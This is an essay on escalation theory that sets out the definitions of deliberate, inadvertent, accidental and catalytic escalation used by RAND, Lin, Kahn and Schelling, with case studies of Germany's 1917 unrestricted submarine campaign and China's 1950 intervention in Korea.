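# Deliberate, inadvertent, accidental and catalytic escalation, and where a machine's unordered step belongs

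## What escalation is and how the four mechanisms are told apart

Escalation is the process by which a conflict grows more intense or spreads, as when a border clash becomes an invasion or a conventional war turns nuclear. Strategists studied it closely during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union could each turn a small war into a catastrophe. They distinguish four mechanisms. In deliberate escalation, leaders choose to escalate. In inadvertent escalation, they launch an attack they consider routine, but the enemy sees it as much graver. Accidental escalation results from a mishap, such as a bomb falling in the wrong place. In catalytic escalation, a third country draws two others into a fight for its own reasons.

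Telling the four mechanisms apart depends on what people meant, what they knew, and who provoked them. This is harder when a naval mine, an automatic launch system or an AI model takes a step that no person decided on at that moment. Whether such a step fits one of the four categories depends on their exact definitions, which differ between writers more than the shared vocabulary suggests.

### Thresholds

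The rest of the vocabulary depends on a definition of escalation from RAND, an American research organisation. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and three colleagues, defines escalation as an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that crosses a threshold. A threshold is a line whose crossing at least one participant considers significant. *Understanding Escalation* (2025), by Mazarr, Massicot and colleagues, adopts this definition for a checklist of fifteen factors that bear on how risky an American policy is.

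More violence is therefore not enough to make an escalation. After Germany introduced poison gas in the First World War, the Allies responded with their own, and neither side saw this as much of a further escalation. The size of a step does not determine its importance either. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage and killed more people than any later air attack on Japan, including the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, yet the leaders of both countries saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase of the war. Sometimes no single step stands out. American submarines sank more and more Japanese merchant shipping until the Japanese economy collapsed, but RAND finds no one action in that campaign that changed the terms of the conflict.

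Earlier work had also defined escalation as crossing a line. Glaser and Davis (1983), in *Treatment of Escalation in the Rand Strategy Assessment Center*, objected that the everyday meaning, more fighting over a wider area, ignores context. They preferred to speak of crossing a limit, so that analysts would not have to say how large a step must be before it counts. They took the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, who had argued that enemies bargain over the limits of a war mostly without talking, and that the limits must therefore be conspicuous, such as a river, a national border, or the difference between a nuclear explosive and a chemical one. Limits of that kind work because both sides can see them, whereas the 2008 definition requires only that one side believe there is a line, even if the other is unaware of it.

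Thresholds are therefore subjective. They "exist in the minds of the actors", in RAND's words, and RAND's best example is Operation Deliberate Force, NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army. Late in the campaign, US Navy Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an air-defence target in western Bosnia, the first use of cruise missiles in the conflict. NATO's planners had chosen the Tomahawk because it suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw a major escalation. They drew the same conclusion when NATO extended its attacks on air defences from eastern to western Bosnia, which it had done simply because enough aircraft had become available. Allies also disagreed about where the thresholds lay. Italy refused to host American F-117 stealth aircraft because it considered their deployment highly escalatory, while US officers saw little political difference between a 2,000-pound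 bomb dropped from an F-117 and the same bomb dropped from an F-16.

Western leaders would have treated the use of chemical weapons on the battlefield as a grave step. Davis and Stan (1984), in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, read the unclassified Soviet literature and concluded that Moscow seemed to see it more as a tactical choice, without the gravity of using nuclear weapons.

Better intelligence would help only up to a point in cases like these, because some thresholds do not exist until someone crosses them. American leaders themselves, according to RAND, cannot say in advance how they would respond if an enemy deliberately destroyed US satellites, so an opponent has no existing threshold to discover.

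Analysts often sort escalation by what grows. Vertical escalation brings in new weapons or new kinds of target, and horizontal escalation carries the fighting into new territory. The four mechanisms instead describe how the crossing came about. States can slide into worse wars without meaning to, which the most famous image in the field tends to hide. In 1965 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, and climbing a ladder takes effort and purpose. The 2008 study objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder" and suggests a steep mountainside instead, with the worst war at the bottom.

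### From Kahn's list to the four mechanisms

Before the ladder, Kahn had asked how a nuclear war might begin. Kahn (1960), writing in the journal *Daedalus*, gave five possibilities, roughly in the order of likelihood he assigned to them:

- accidental war
- "rationality of irrationality", by which he meant contests like the game of Chicken, where each side tries to look too reckless to back down
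- calculation, which took in preventive and pre-emptive war
- escalation
- catalytic war, which an ambitious or desperate third nation brings about

He warned that the list was incomplete and that its items overlapped.

Kahn already used two of the later names, but he treated escalation and accident as separate routes to war. Later writers made accident one of the ways in which escalation happens. His category of "accidental war" was also broad. It included false alarms, unauthorised behaviour, mechanical failure, human error and what he called self-fulfilling prophecy, which he thought the greatest danger in the category. In a self-fulfilling prophecy, one side receives an ambiguous warning and takes a precaution. The other side mistakes the precaution for preparation to attack and takes one of its own, which seems to confirm the original fear. The exchange can go on until neither side can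 turn back. This can happen without any malfunction. Both sides mean to do what they do but misjudge how it will look, so on the modern definitions this is inadvertent escalation.

Schelling used the words just as freely. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." By "accidental war" he meant a war that a government starts in haste after a false alarm, a misunderstanding or somebody's mischief, because it fears the other side is about to strike first. At one point he called much the same thing "inadvertent war". He concluded that accidental war, like any other, can be deterred. The RAND study holds that accidents need to be managed and cannot be deterred. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Schelling was considering the decision that follows an accident, which a government can be deterred from making,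 while the RAND study considers the accident itself.

Other writers of the period used the terms in other ways. In *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller applied the term to wars caused by strategic miscalculation and political misunderstanding as well as mechanical failure, and thought fallible human judgement a likelier cause of war than defective weapons. In a 1962 passage that survives as the Hudson Institute's *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn expected the risk of "inadvertent war" to rise partly because there would be more weapons and missiles, which sounds closer to the modern "accidental". Readers of Cold War texts therefore have to work out from context what an author meant by either phrase.

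The modern classification took time to appear, even at RAND. When Glaser and Davis reviewed escalation theory in 1983, they listed six things that make escalation hard to control: the desire to win, stakes that rise as losses mount, forces that reward whoever strikes first, misperception, fatalism, and poor communications. These are pressures on a decision-maker, and only misperception corresponds at all closely to a later mechanism. The 2008 study separated the pressures from the mechanisms and named three mechanisms: deliberate, inadvertent and accidental.

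Interest in catalytic escalation revived with the study of conflict over computer networks, where an attacker can easily hide. The National Academies' *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*, a chapter in a 2009 report on cyberattack, discusses inadvertent escalation and catalytic conflict separately. Herbert Lin, a physicist who co-wrote the report, based his 2012 article *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* largely on that chapter. The article lists four basic types of escalation: deliberate, inadvertent, accidental and catalytic.

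The three-part list is still used alongside the four-part one. Schneider (2026), writing on cyber operations and nuclear stability, argues that highly centralised command networks can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complex and entangled networks raise the risk of inadvertent escalation or accidental nuclear use. Catalytic attack is also still discussed separately in nuclear writing. Hayes (2018), in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War*, revisits this old concept, in which a weak nuclear state, hoping to gain, draws stronger ones into a nuclear war.

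### Two sets of definitions

| Mechanism | RAND (2008) | Lin (2012) |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | An intended act whose author recognises that it could or will escalate the conflict, and thinks it worth doing despite that or because of it | An act with a specific purpose, such as gaining an advantage, avoiding defeat, sending a signal or penalising the enemy |
| Inadvertent | An intended act that crosses a threshold which matters to the enemy, but which the actor does not see or thinks unimportant | An intended act that one party does not believe to be escalatory and another party interprets as escalatory |
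| Accidental | The consequence of an event that the leaders did not intend in the first place | An operational action whose direct effects the people who ordered it did not intend |
| Catalytic | No such category | A third party succeeds in provoking two others into conflict |

The definitions of deliberate and inadvertent escalation are nearly the same in both columns. Lin refers to purposes and RAND to recognising a risk, but it is hard to think of a case that the two would classify differently. Their underlying ideas of escalation differ in a way that matters a little more. Lin counts any rise in the level of conflict as escalation, even from zero. That leaves room for the catalytic case, in which two states may have been at peace until a third interfered.

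The main disagreement is over "accidental" escalation. The RAND study classes an event as accidental if the leaders did not intend it. This covers navigation errors, mechanical failures and misidentified targets, but also deliberate acts by troops who misunderstand or disregard what their national leaders want. The study's example is the abuse of Iraqi prisoners by American personnel at Abu Ghraib in 2003, which it calls the most significant accidental escalation in recent US operations. The abuse was not an accident in the ordinary sense, but it counts as accidental escalation here because the leadership did not intend it and it increased hostility and resistance to US forces across Iraq.

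Under Lin's definition, escalation is accidental when an operation's direct effects differ from what the person who ordered it intended. This suits cyberattacks well, because an attacker often knows too little about a target to predict what an operation will do to it. Suppose a government orders an attack on one air-defence computer, and the program also shuts down a hospital on the same network. Lin's definition plainly makes this accidental. Under RAND's definition, the answer depends on what counts as "the event". If the event is the attack, which the government intended, the case looks inadvertent. But the hospital shutdown seems the better choice, since it is what crossed the threshold, and the government did not intend it, so the case is accidental under both definitions.

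Other cases are harder to reconcile. Suppose a colonel orders an unauthorised strike and achieves exactly the result he wanted. Under RAND's definition the escalation is accidental, because the national leadership did not intend it. Lin's definition, taken literally, excludes it, because the person who gave the order intended the effects. Or suppose an electrical fault launches a missile. RAND's definition covers this case, but Lin's does not apply, because nobody gave an order from which the effects could depart. Lin's examples are wider than his definition, however. They include units that take unauthorised actions, and he clearly means to cover such cases.

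It is sensible to take the broader reading, which the examples in both works support. On this reading, accidental escalation is escalation from an event that the responsible leaders did not intend, whether a malfunction, a strike on the wrong target or an unauthorised act. The responsible leaders are those with authority over the force or system that acted. More recent RAND work by Mazarr and colleagues fits this reading. They speak of "true accidents", such as a collision between two countries' aircraft, but they too include the soldier who uses force in violation of orders.

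### Three questions

With the definitions settled, an analyst who knows that some event has crossed a threshold can place it by asking three questions.

1. Did the responsible leaders intend the act?
2. Did they recognise that it could cross a threshold?
3. Did an outside party set it off?

If the leaders did not intend the act, the escalation is accidental, whatever they recognised. If they intended it and saw that it could cross a threshold, it is deliberate. If they intended it but did not see this, or thought the threshold unimportant, it is inadvertent. "The act" has to mean the thing that crossed the threshold, as the hospital example showed. A pilot whose bomb goes astray intended to drop the bomb but did not intend to hit what it hit.

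Both of these questions concern the state of mind of whoever acted, while the question about an outside party concerns where the chain of events began. Catalytic escalation can therefore overlap with any of the other three types. It will usually include deliberate escalation, since the third party knows what it is doing, and the victim who hits back at the wrong country may also be escalating deliberately.

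An invented example shows how the questions work. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, are fighting a limited conventional war. A radar station on Blue's coast guides Blue's fighter aircraft and is also part of the network that would warn Blue's leaders of a nuclear attack. An explosion destroys the station.

If Red's leaders ordered an air strike on the station knowing its second function, the escalation is deliberate, whatever their reasons. They may have wanted to blind the fighters and accepted the nuclear risk. Or they may have wanted Blue to feel that risk, in line with Schelling's view of escalation as a "competition in risk taking".

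If Red's leaders ordered the same strike with the same aircraft but believed that the station only guided fighters, the escalation is inadvertent, because they intended the strike but did not see the threshold. The political scientist Barry Posen found a similar danger in NATO's war plans in the 1980s.

Or Red's leaders ordered a raid on a bridge a few kilometres away, and a bomb with a faulty guidance unit hit the radar station. This escalation is accidental because the leaders never intended to hit the station. It would also be accidental if a Red pilot, angry about the loss of a friend, had attacked the station against orders.

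In the last version, a third state, Green, hit the station in a false-flag operation, using a drone that carried Red's markings. Blue believes the markings and bombs a radar station in Red. The escalation is catalytic because an outside party set it off. Green's strike is deliberate when judged by the other two questions, and Blue's reply may well be too, since Blue's leaders ordered it and could see that it might widen the war. Red alone has neither done nor decided anything, and from its point of view Blue's attack is unprovoked.

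Blue's leaders see the same wreckage in every case and cannot directly observe Red's intentions. Mazarr and colleagues think that a state that suffers an inadvertent escalation will probably presume it was deliberate, especially in a war or an intense crisis. The victim's response therefore depends on what it believes the attacker intended, even though the attacker's actual intent determines which mechanism was at work.

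Even with full access to the records, the question "did they recognise it?" can be hard to answer, because a government is many people. RAND gives the example of the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, who ordered his army to carry out its mobilisation plan in the summer of 1914. The plan required German troops to cross into Belgium and seize the rail junction at Liège. This would bring in Britain, which was committed by treaty to defend Belgium, and a central aim of German diplomacy was to keep Britain out of the war. The army knew about Liège, but the chancellor did not, and only the army could have told him. RAND still treats the case as inadvertent, because the person who gave the order did not know what it entailed.

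All of this rests on an assumption that the study states only in passing. It calls it "almost axiomatic" that "weapons do not escalate; rather, people escalate with weapons." The questions about intention and recognition can only be asked of a person.

Telling the mechanisms apart is also useful in practice because their remedies differ. A state tempted to escalate deliberately can be deterred by a threat of punishment or by defences that would deny it the benefit. Deterrence does not prevent inadvertent escalation, because the leaders do not realise they have a choice to make and first need information. In the radar example, Blue could tell Red what the station is for, but it may not want to reveal a weak point. This reluctance is a common obstacle. To reduce accidental escalation, a state needs more reliable equipment, better training and clear rules of engagement for its own forces. RAND's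 study has no catalytic category, so it proposes no remedy for catalytic escalation. The natural candidate is attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for an act. Blue's best protection against Green is to check whose drone it was before retaliating.

### Mixed cases

RAND describes its mechanisms as ideal types, which real conflicts seldom match exactly. A single event can combine features of several mechanisms, and one mechanism can lead to another. For example, an accident can provoke a deliberate reply, which then crosses a line that the replying side did not know about. After a few such rounds, no single label describes how the war escalated.

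The Gulf of Tonkin incident shows both kinds of mixture. On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese patrol boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox*. Two days later *Maddox* and a second destroyer, *Turner Joy*, spent hours defending themselves against further attacks that historians now agree never took place. The United States answered with air raids on North Vietnamese naval facilities, and within days Congress had authorised the president to use force in defence of South Vietnam. The RAND study lists the incident as accidental escalation, and certainly nobody planned the phantom attack. But Washington ordered the air raids knowing that they were a serious step. The study concedes that deliberate escalation based on a false report resembles accidental escalation in some ways. Schelling would presumably have said that what counted was the decision the accident triggered.

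The line between deliberate and inadvertent escalation is also blurred, because leaders can recognise a risk to different degrees. Suppose Red's intelligence service had warned of a small chance that the radar station served Blue's nuclear warning network, and Red's ministers read the warning but approved the strike anyway. They recognised that the strike could cross a threshold, so by the bare definition it was deliberate. Yet if they badly underestimated how Blue would react, it could still be called inadvertent on RAND's account. The definitions don't specify how large a leader's misjudgement must be for escalation to count as inadvertent.

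Cyber conflict makes it harder to decide who is an outsider. The National Academies' chapter considers "patriotic hackers", private citizens who attack a rival country's computers in a time of tension. Their government does not control them, but the victim is likely to believe that the government is behind the attack. If the hackers count as part of their country's side, the attack is unauthorised and the escalation is accidental. If they count as a third party, the escalation begins to look catalytic, although they may not have wanted to start a war. The chapter adds that a government might direct, inspire or merely tolerate such people while hiding its involvement. If it directed them, the escalation would be deliberate, but an investigator might never be able to prove it.

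Remedies can also work against each other. RAND warns that steps a state takes to deter an enemy from escalating on purpose may make accidents more likely, and that reassurances meant to prevent a misunderstanding may persuade the enemy that it can escalate safely.

In one of their mixed cases, a government adopts a policy that escalates nothing by itself but makes an escalatory accident more likely later. For example, it might keep armed aircraft close to a disputed border, and months afterwards one of them strays across and shoots. The leaders intended the patrols but not the shooting, and they may or may not have thought about where the patrols could lead. The question of intention therefore has a different answer for the shot than for the decision to send the aircraft.

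## Deliberate escalation: Germany's submarine decision of January 1917

In late 1916 Germany was holding its front lines in the First World War but had no obvious way to win. Its enemies had more people and more money, and Britain's naval blockade was reducing its supplies of food and fuel. The head of its general staff had concluded in January 1916 that land forces alone could not end the war. The navy proposed to end it by using submarines, or U-boats, to sink the merchant ships that supplied Britain.

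Gay explains in *Germany Unleashes the U-Boats* (2026), a collection of documents on the decision, that the law of war at sea required a warship to stop an unarmed merchant ship, search it, and see to the safety of its crew before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to gunfire and ramming. Unrestricted submarine warfare meant ignoring these rules and sinking ships around the British Isles without warning, including neutral ones.

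German leaders knew that the United States was the neutral that mattered most. U-boats had already killed hundreds of Americans, and in April 1916, after a crisis with Washington, Germany promised to keep to the rules. The American protests and the German promise made the threshold unusually easy to see. That summer the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, told the commander of the battle fleet that an unrestricted campaign would put "the fate of the German Empire" in the hands of a U-boat commander. The remark appears in *German Naval Policy, 1916‑1917*, a chapter from a history of the naval war.

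### Holtzendorff's arithmetic

The navy made its case in a memorandum that Holtzendorff (1916), the chief of the Admiralty Staff, sent to Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, head of the general staff, on 22 December. Holtzendorff put the British merchant fleet at about 20 million tons. He subtracted ships serving the armed forces or Britain's allies, sailing along the coast or undergoing repairs. That left at most 8 million tons to supply the country, and port records suggested only 6.75 million. With foreign ships added, he estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain, of which perhaps 3 million was neutral.

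He expected U-boats to sink 600,000 tons a month, or 3 million tons in five months. He also expected fear to keep away at least two fifths of the neutral shipping, which would remove another 1.2 million. The combined loss of 4.2 million tons was 39 per cent of the total, matching the fall in British trade that he forecast. The limited campaign already under way was sinking 400,000 tons a month. Over five months it would cut trade by only about 18 per cent, which he thought too little to force Britain to make peace.

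Holtzendorff based his timetable on the harvest. Crops had failed across much of the world, and he believed that North America would have almost no wheat to spare from about February. Britain would have to fetch grain from as far away as Australia, which would tie up another 720,000 tons of shipping. If the campaign began by 1 February, he wrote, Britain would have to sue for peace within five months, before the new harvest came in.

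The historian Holger Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* (2000) describes this as a guarantee of success by "slide-rule calculations". But Holtzendorff's conclusion that a 39 per cent loss of trade would make Britain surrender was a judgement about people. He assumed that the British government lacked the authority to impose strict rationing and that the public lacked the discipline to bear it. He also called panic an essential condition of success, so he wanted the campaign to start on the day Germany announced it.

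He wrote that war with the United States was so serious that Germany should take every step to avoid it, but that fear of it should not make Germany give up a weapon that promised victory. He then assumed that the United States would enter the war and considered how much harm this would do. American troops could not cross the Atlantic in large numbers, he argued, because there would be too few ships to carry them, and American money could not replace sunken ships. He concluded that peace by August would have to come "at the cost of a break with the United States".

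### The decision at Pless

On 8 January 1917 the military leaders agreed unanimously to go ahead with the submarine campaign, and to seek a new chancellor if Bethmann-Hollweg refused. The formal decision followed the next day at army headquarters in Pless. Bethmann-Hollweg had opposed the campaign for a year, and his deputy had said it would lead to ruin, but Bethmann-Hollweg did not resist at the meeting.

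A German parliamentary inquiry reported in 1920, in a text that Gay reprints, that everyone who took part in the decision saw clearly that it would lead to war with the United States. Hindsight may have influenced that finding, since the inquiry's members were writing after Germany's defeat. However, Holtzendorff's memorandum, written before the meeting, plainly accepts a break with Washington. Hindenburg's words also support the finding, although translations differ. In one he says that Germany is "counting on the possibility of war with America", and in another that it fully expects such a war. Either version makes the decision deliberate, because the definition requires only that the decision-makers recognise the risk.

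The leaders also passed up a late chance to reconsider. President Woodrow Wilson had been trying to bring the two sides to a peace conference, at first with German encouragement, and in late January he renewed his offer. Some U-boats had already sailed, and the navy told Bethmann-Hollweg that it could not call them back. The inquiry doubted this but concluded that nobody in power would have recalled them anyway.

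Germany informed Washington on 31 January and began the campaign the next day. Wilson broke off relations on 3 February, and the United States entered the war on 6 April.

### A failed forecast

Much of what Holtzendorff predicted came true, but Britain did not sue for peace. For several months the U-boats sank at least as much shipping as he had promised. He was also largely right about the American army, which did not become a major force on the Western Front for another year. But Britain put merchant ships into convoys with naval escorts, over the Royal Navy's objections, and sinkings fell. The public put up with shortages and, late in the war, rationing. By the autumn of 1918 Germany faced an enemy backed by American men and supplies, and its generals told the Kaiser that the war was lost.

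Germany's escalation was deliberate, even though its leaders plainly did not intend the result. They knew the sinkings would cross an American threshold and expected the United States to react, but they wrongly believed Britain would collapse before that reaction mattered. For escalation to be inadvertent, the mistake has to concern the threshold itself, as it would have if the Germans had believed the United States would tolerate the sinkings. RAND notes that the results of deliberate escalation may not be quite what the leaders expected.

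A better argument for the inadvertent label is that a bad enough misjudgement of a known risk can blur the line between deliberate and inadvertent escalation, and Holtzendorff did dismiss American power too easily. But the opposing view was available to the people who decided. Germany's ambassador in Washington believed that America could wage war effectively if it chose to, and the civilian leaders had argued for months that American entry would be disastrous. The generals heard this argument and rejected it. Bethmann-Hollweg also understood what he was agreeing to, unlike in the summer of 1914, when he had not known that his army's plan would send troops into Belgium.

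### Why states escalate on purpose

One of RAND's two main kinds of motive for deliberate escalation is instrumental, meaning that a state expects the step itself to improve its position, for example by weakening the enemy or ending the war sooner. RAND's examples include the submarine campaign and more desperate acts, such as Germany's V-1 and V-2 missile attacks on Britain near the end of the Second World War.

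The motive is suggestive when a state escalates to signal what it may do next. RAND's best-known example is Operation Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. American planners gradually chose more important targets, closer to Hanoi, and dropped more bombs. They hoped that North Vietnam would expect still heavier bombing and stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The message was less clear than they intended. RAND doubts that a clearer one would have worked, because the United States was never willing to inflict enough damage to change North Vietnam's mind.

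Many acts have both motives. The Germans wanted to sink ships, but Holtzendorff also counted on each sinking to warn other neutral crews to stay in port. Germany was not trying to send the United States a message, however, and would have been delighted if Washington had ignored the campaign. In Rolling Thunder, by contrast, escalation was attractive partly because the other side would notice it.

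### Deterring a deliberate step

A state can deter deliberate escalation by threatening punishment, by convincing the enemy that the step will not work (denial), or by offering a reward for restraint. All three were possible in the winter of 1916–17, but they failed to deter Germany, which shows how hard deterrence can be.

The punishment Germany faced was war with the United States. The Germans took this threat seriously, though enemies often dismiss such threats as bluffs. They went ahead because they expected to win before American troops could arrive and thought they had little left to lose. Holtzendorff saw the alternative as mutual exhaustion and the end of Germany's future as a world power. Hindenburg said the situation could not get worse. RAND warns that threats of punishment lose their force against an enemy with so much at stake.

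Denial might have been a better deterrent. Holtzendorff's case depended on sinking 600,000 tons a month, and if Britain had already been running convoys in 1916, the Germans would have had good reason to doubt that figure. Britain adopted convoys only after the campaign had begun, too late to discourage the decision, but they could still protect ships. RAND sees this as an advantage of denial, since the defences remain useful if deterrence fails. It adds that the defences must be truly defensive. Fighter patrols over one's own cities threaten nobody, but bombing the enemy's air bases to protect those cities may itself cross a threshold.

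The reward was a negotiated peace. Bethmann-Hollweg later told the inquiry that he had hoped for an encouraging answer to the peace proposal that Germany and its allies made in December 1916, because it would have helped him resist the navy. The enemy's reply was not encouraging. By then the military leaders wanted victory and regarded Wilson's mediation as interference.

### The threat that leaves something to chance

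In January 1917 the German leaders expected the reaction they were provoking. Escalation is harder to classify when leaders deliberately create only a risk of something terrible and hope it never happens.

Schelling (1980) analyses this tactic in *The Strategy of Conflict*. If a state threatens nuclear war over a limited dispute, its opponent may doubt that it would destroy itself to make a point. Schelling compares this to a person in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." The other passenger will not believe it. But if the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other has a reason to row. Schelling calls the rocking a threat that leaves something to chance, because the person doing it no longer fully controls whether the boat tips over.

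Brinkmanship is the same tactic between states. Schelling defines it as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He pictures the brink as a slope that grows steeper and more slippery. A person on it may fall despite every effort not to, dragging down an opponent tied to the same rope. He believed the United States used such a risk successfully when it sent troops to Lebanon in 1958.

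Simple algebra shows why a leader might prefer to threaten a small risk of war rather than certain war. Suppose that getting its way is worth 1 to each side and giving way is worth 0, while war is worth −X to the opponent and −Y to the threatening state. Let *p* be the chance of war if the opponent refuses to give way. Refusing is then worth (1 − *p*) − *p*X to the opponent. This is worse than giving way when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + X), so the threatened risk must exceed that value.

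The risk is also present before the opponent can give way, just as the boat may tip while the passenger is reaching for the oars. Schelling assumes this risk is proportional to the threat, *p*, and writes it as *ap*. The threat is then worth (1 − *ap*) − *ap*Y to the state making it, which is positive only if *p* is less than 1/(*a*(1 + Y)).

If X and Y are both 19 and *a* is one fifth, *p* must lie between 5 and 25 per cent. Threatening certain war would create a 20 per cent chance of war even with an opponent who was about to give in, so the state would do better to make no threat. The smallest threat that works lowers this chance to about 1 per cent. A cautious leader could reasonably accept that risk and still end up at war.

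There is a case for calling that war deliberate under the definition, because the leaders recognised that their actions could lead to war and went ahead. RAND accordingly treats brinkmanship as a form of deliberate, suggestive escalation. The policy also depended on the danger, since the threat would have frightened nobody if war had been impossible. Leaders who used the possibility of war to get what they wanted can hardly call the resulting war an accident.

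One argument against calling such a war deliberate is that the leaders were trying to avoid it. It may start with a false alarm, a mechanical failure or an officer who exceeds his authority, which are standard causes of accidental escalation. It also seems too sweeping to call a war deliberate whenever leaders knew it could happen. Almost any military move in a crisis carries some risk of war, so hardly any war would count as accidental under that definition.

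It is best to treat raising the risk of war and the war itself as separate events. Raising the risk is a deliberate act, and if the other side sees it as crossing a threshold, it is deliberate escalation. If war then begins because a frightened officer fires without orders, that shot crosses the next threshold by accident. The leaders still bear much of the blase because they made such a shot more likely, but the type of escalation depends on how the threshold was crossed, not on who is to blame. Bethmann-Hollweg's worry in 1916 fits this pattern. If a U-boat captain had broken his orders during the restricted campaign and sunk an American liner, the escalation would have been accidental, even though Berlin had knowingly run the risk.

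This answer works less well for another of Schelling's examples. He imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if it lands on a certain number. Its owner tells the enemy the odds and cannot stop the box until the enemy complies. If the number comes up, the box has done what its owner set it to do, at odds the owner chose. Nothing has broken and nobody has disobeyed, so "accidental" seems the wrong word. Yet the owner hoped the number would never come up, and made no decision on the day it did.

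## Inadvertent escalation: Korea in 1950 and NATO's plans against Soviet submarines

The owner of Schelling's box knows that the box may start a war. In inadvertent escalation, leaders order something they expect the enemy to tolerate, and learn too late that they were wrong. One of RAND's main examples is the American-led advance into North Korea in the autumn of 1950, which brought China into the Korean War. The example is awkward because China had warned that it would intervene.

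### The advance into North Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950 across the 38th parallel, which divided the two states. By early August it held the whole peninsula except for a pocket around the port of Busan. United Nations forces under General Douglas MacArthur, most of them American, defended that pocket. On 15 September they also landed at Incheon, far behind the North Korean lines, and by the end of the month had retaken Seoul.

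President Harry Truman now had to decide whether to stop at the parallel. The United States had entered the war to rescue South Korea, but Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the rescue would be pointless if the North could invade again. On 27 September Truman authorised MacArthur to cross the parallel and destroy the North Korean army. The American aim had grown to include unifying Korea under an elected government.

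Washington did not want a war with China, so it put limits in MacArthur's orders. He could cross the 38th parallel only if neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened and Washington did not expect them to. He was to use only South Korean troops near the Chinese border. South Korean units crossed the parallel on 1 October, and American forces began to follow about a week later, after the UN General Assembly approved.

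The United States had no reliable way of talking to the Communist government in Beijing, so Chinese warnings arrived indirectly. *(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) traces them through the American archives. In early September the US consul general in Hong Kong reported a warning from Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, that China would fight UN forces outside its own territory if they approached the Yalu, the river between China and Korea. Later that month Washington heard that the Chinese chief of staff had promised to resist American provocations. Zhou then spoke publicly, and the Hong Kong newspaper China Mail, in *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950), quoted him as saying that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded its neighbour.

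Zhou gave his plainest warning in the early hours of 3 October, when he summoned the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar. Two days later, Webb (1950), in *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*, told American embassies that Zhou had said China would send troops if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. The Chinese record, published by the Wilson Center as *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), also contains the warning that China would respond if American soldiers crossed. The historian Donggil Kim found no Chinese document with the exemption for South Koreans.

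Chinese troops entered Korea on 19 October. Their first attacks failed to drive the UN forces out, but a huge offensive on 25 November sent them into retreat, and two more years of bloody fighting followed.

### Why Washington thought China was bluffing

Most American officials believed that Moscow made Beijing's decisions, so they watched the Soviet Union, which seemed to be staying out of the war. Soviet diplomats protested only mildly even when American planes attacked a Soviet airfield. The officials reasoned that China would not start a wider war if Moscow did not want one. American intelligence knew about the Chinese troops along the Yalu, according to the Wilson Center's *Chinese and American Misjudgment*, but policymakers did not take the information seriously.

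They also assumed that China's leaders would weigh the military odds as they did. China had barely begun to build an air force, and its army had just fought a long civil war. Acheson thought it would be "sheer madness" for China to intervene. They thought its best chance had been in the summer, when UN forces were barely holding Busan, and on 15 October MacArthur told Truman on Wake Island that this moment had passed. He said China could get at most 60,000 men across the Yalu and that UN forces would slaughter them. The Chinese force that began to cross four days later numbered more than 300,000.

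This reasoning was less foolish than it now looks, because Chinese leaders had been thinking along similar lines. *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (Kim 2018) uses Chinese and Russian records to show that Mao Zedong wanted to intervene in July and August, while North Korea was winning, but that the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, withheld his approval. On 12 October the CIA reported no convincing sign that China intended a full-scale intervention. That same day Mao told Stalin that Chinese troops would not go in, but he reversed that decision about a day later.

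American officials were more mistaken in assuming that Beijing understood their intentions. Acheson and others repeatedly said that the United States had no designs on China. But in June Truman had sent the US Seventh Fleet into the strait between China and Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek, Mao's defeated rival in the civil war, still held out. American aircraft had since hit targets in Manchuria, the Chinese region bordering Korea, supposedly by accident. With an American army also moving north, Chinese leaders had little trust in these assurances.

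A few people in the State Department saw the danger. Edmund Clubb, who ran its China office, warned on 30 September that Chinese leaders might regard the advance as a serious threat to their regime. After Zhou's message to Panikkar, another official, Alexis Johnson, suggested sending only South Korean troops north, to avoid the risk of calling China's bluff. Acheson disagreed, and told British diplomats on 4 October that hesitation would be the greater risk and that it was too late to stop.

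### The 38th parallel or the Yalu

According to RAND, historians long assumed that China intervened because UN forces were approaching the Yalu. In 1992 the political scientist Thomas Christensen published a study of Mao's wartime telegrams and other Chinese evidence, which suggested that the line that mattered to China was probably the 38th parallel. If so, Washington's safeguards were in the wrong place, because they were meant to keep American troops away from the Chinese border and the threshold lay far to the south.

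Other documents partly support Christensen's finding. In early July Zhou told Stalin that China would act if the Americans crossed the parallel. In a message of 3 October, which the Wilson Center (1950) has published in translation, Mao told Stalin that China had originally planned to send several divisions when the enemy crossed. But he said he now feared very serious consequences, and he declined to send the divisions.

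Kim cites this refusal and what followed to argue that crossing the parallel did not settle whether China would intervene. On 5 October the Chinese leadership decided to intervene, counting on Soviet weapons and air cover. On 11 October Stalin said that his air force could not help for at least two months, and Mao called the operation off. On 13 October China's leaders met again, and General Peng Dehuai persuaded them to intervene anyway. Peng expected the Americans and South Koreans to halt at a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, across the narrow waist of the peninsula, once Chinese troops appeared north of it. China could then hold the northern mountains without a fight and spend six months training with Soviet equipment.

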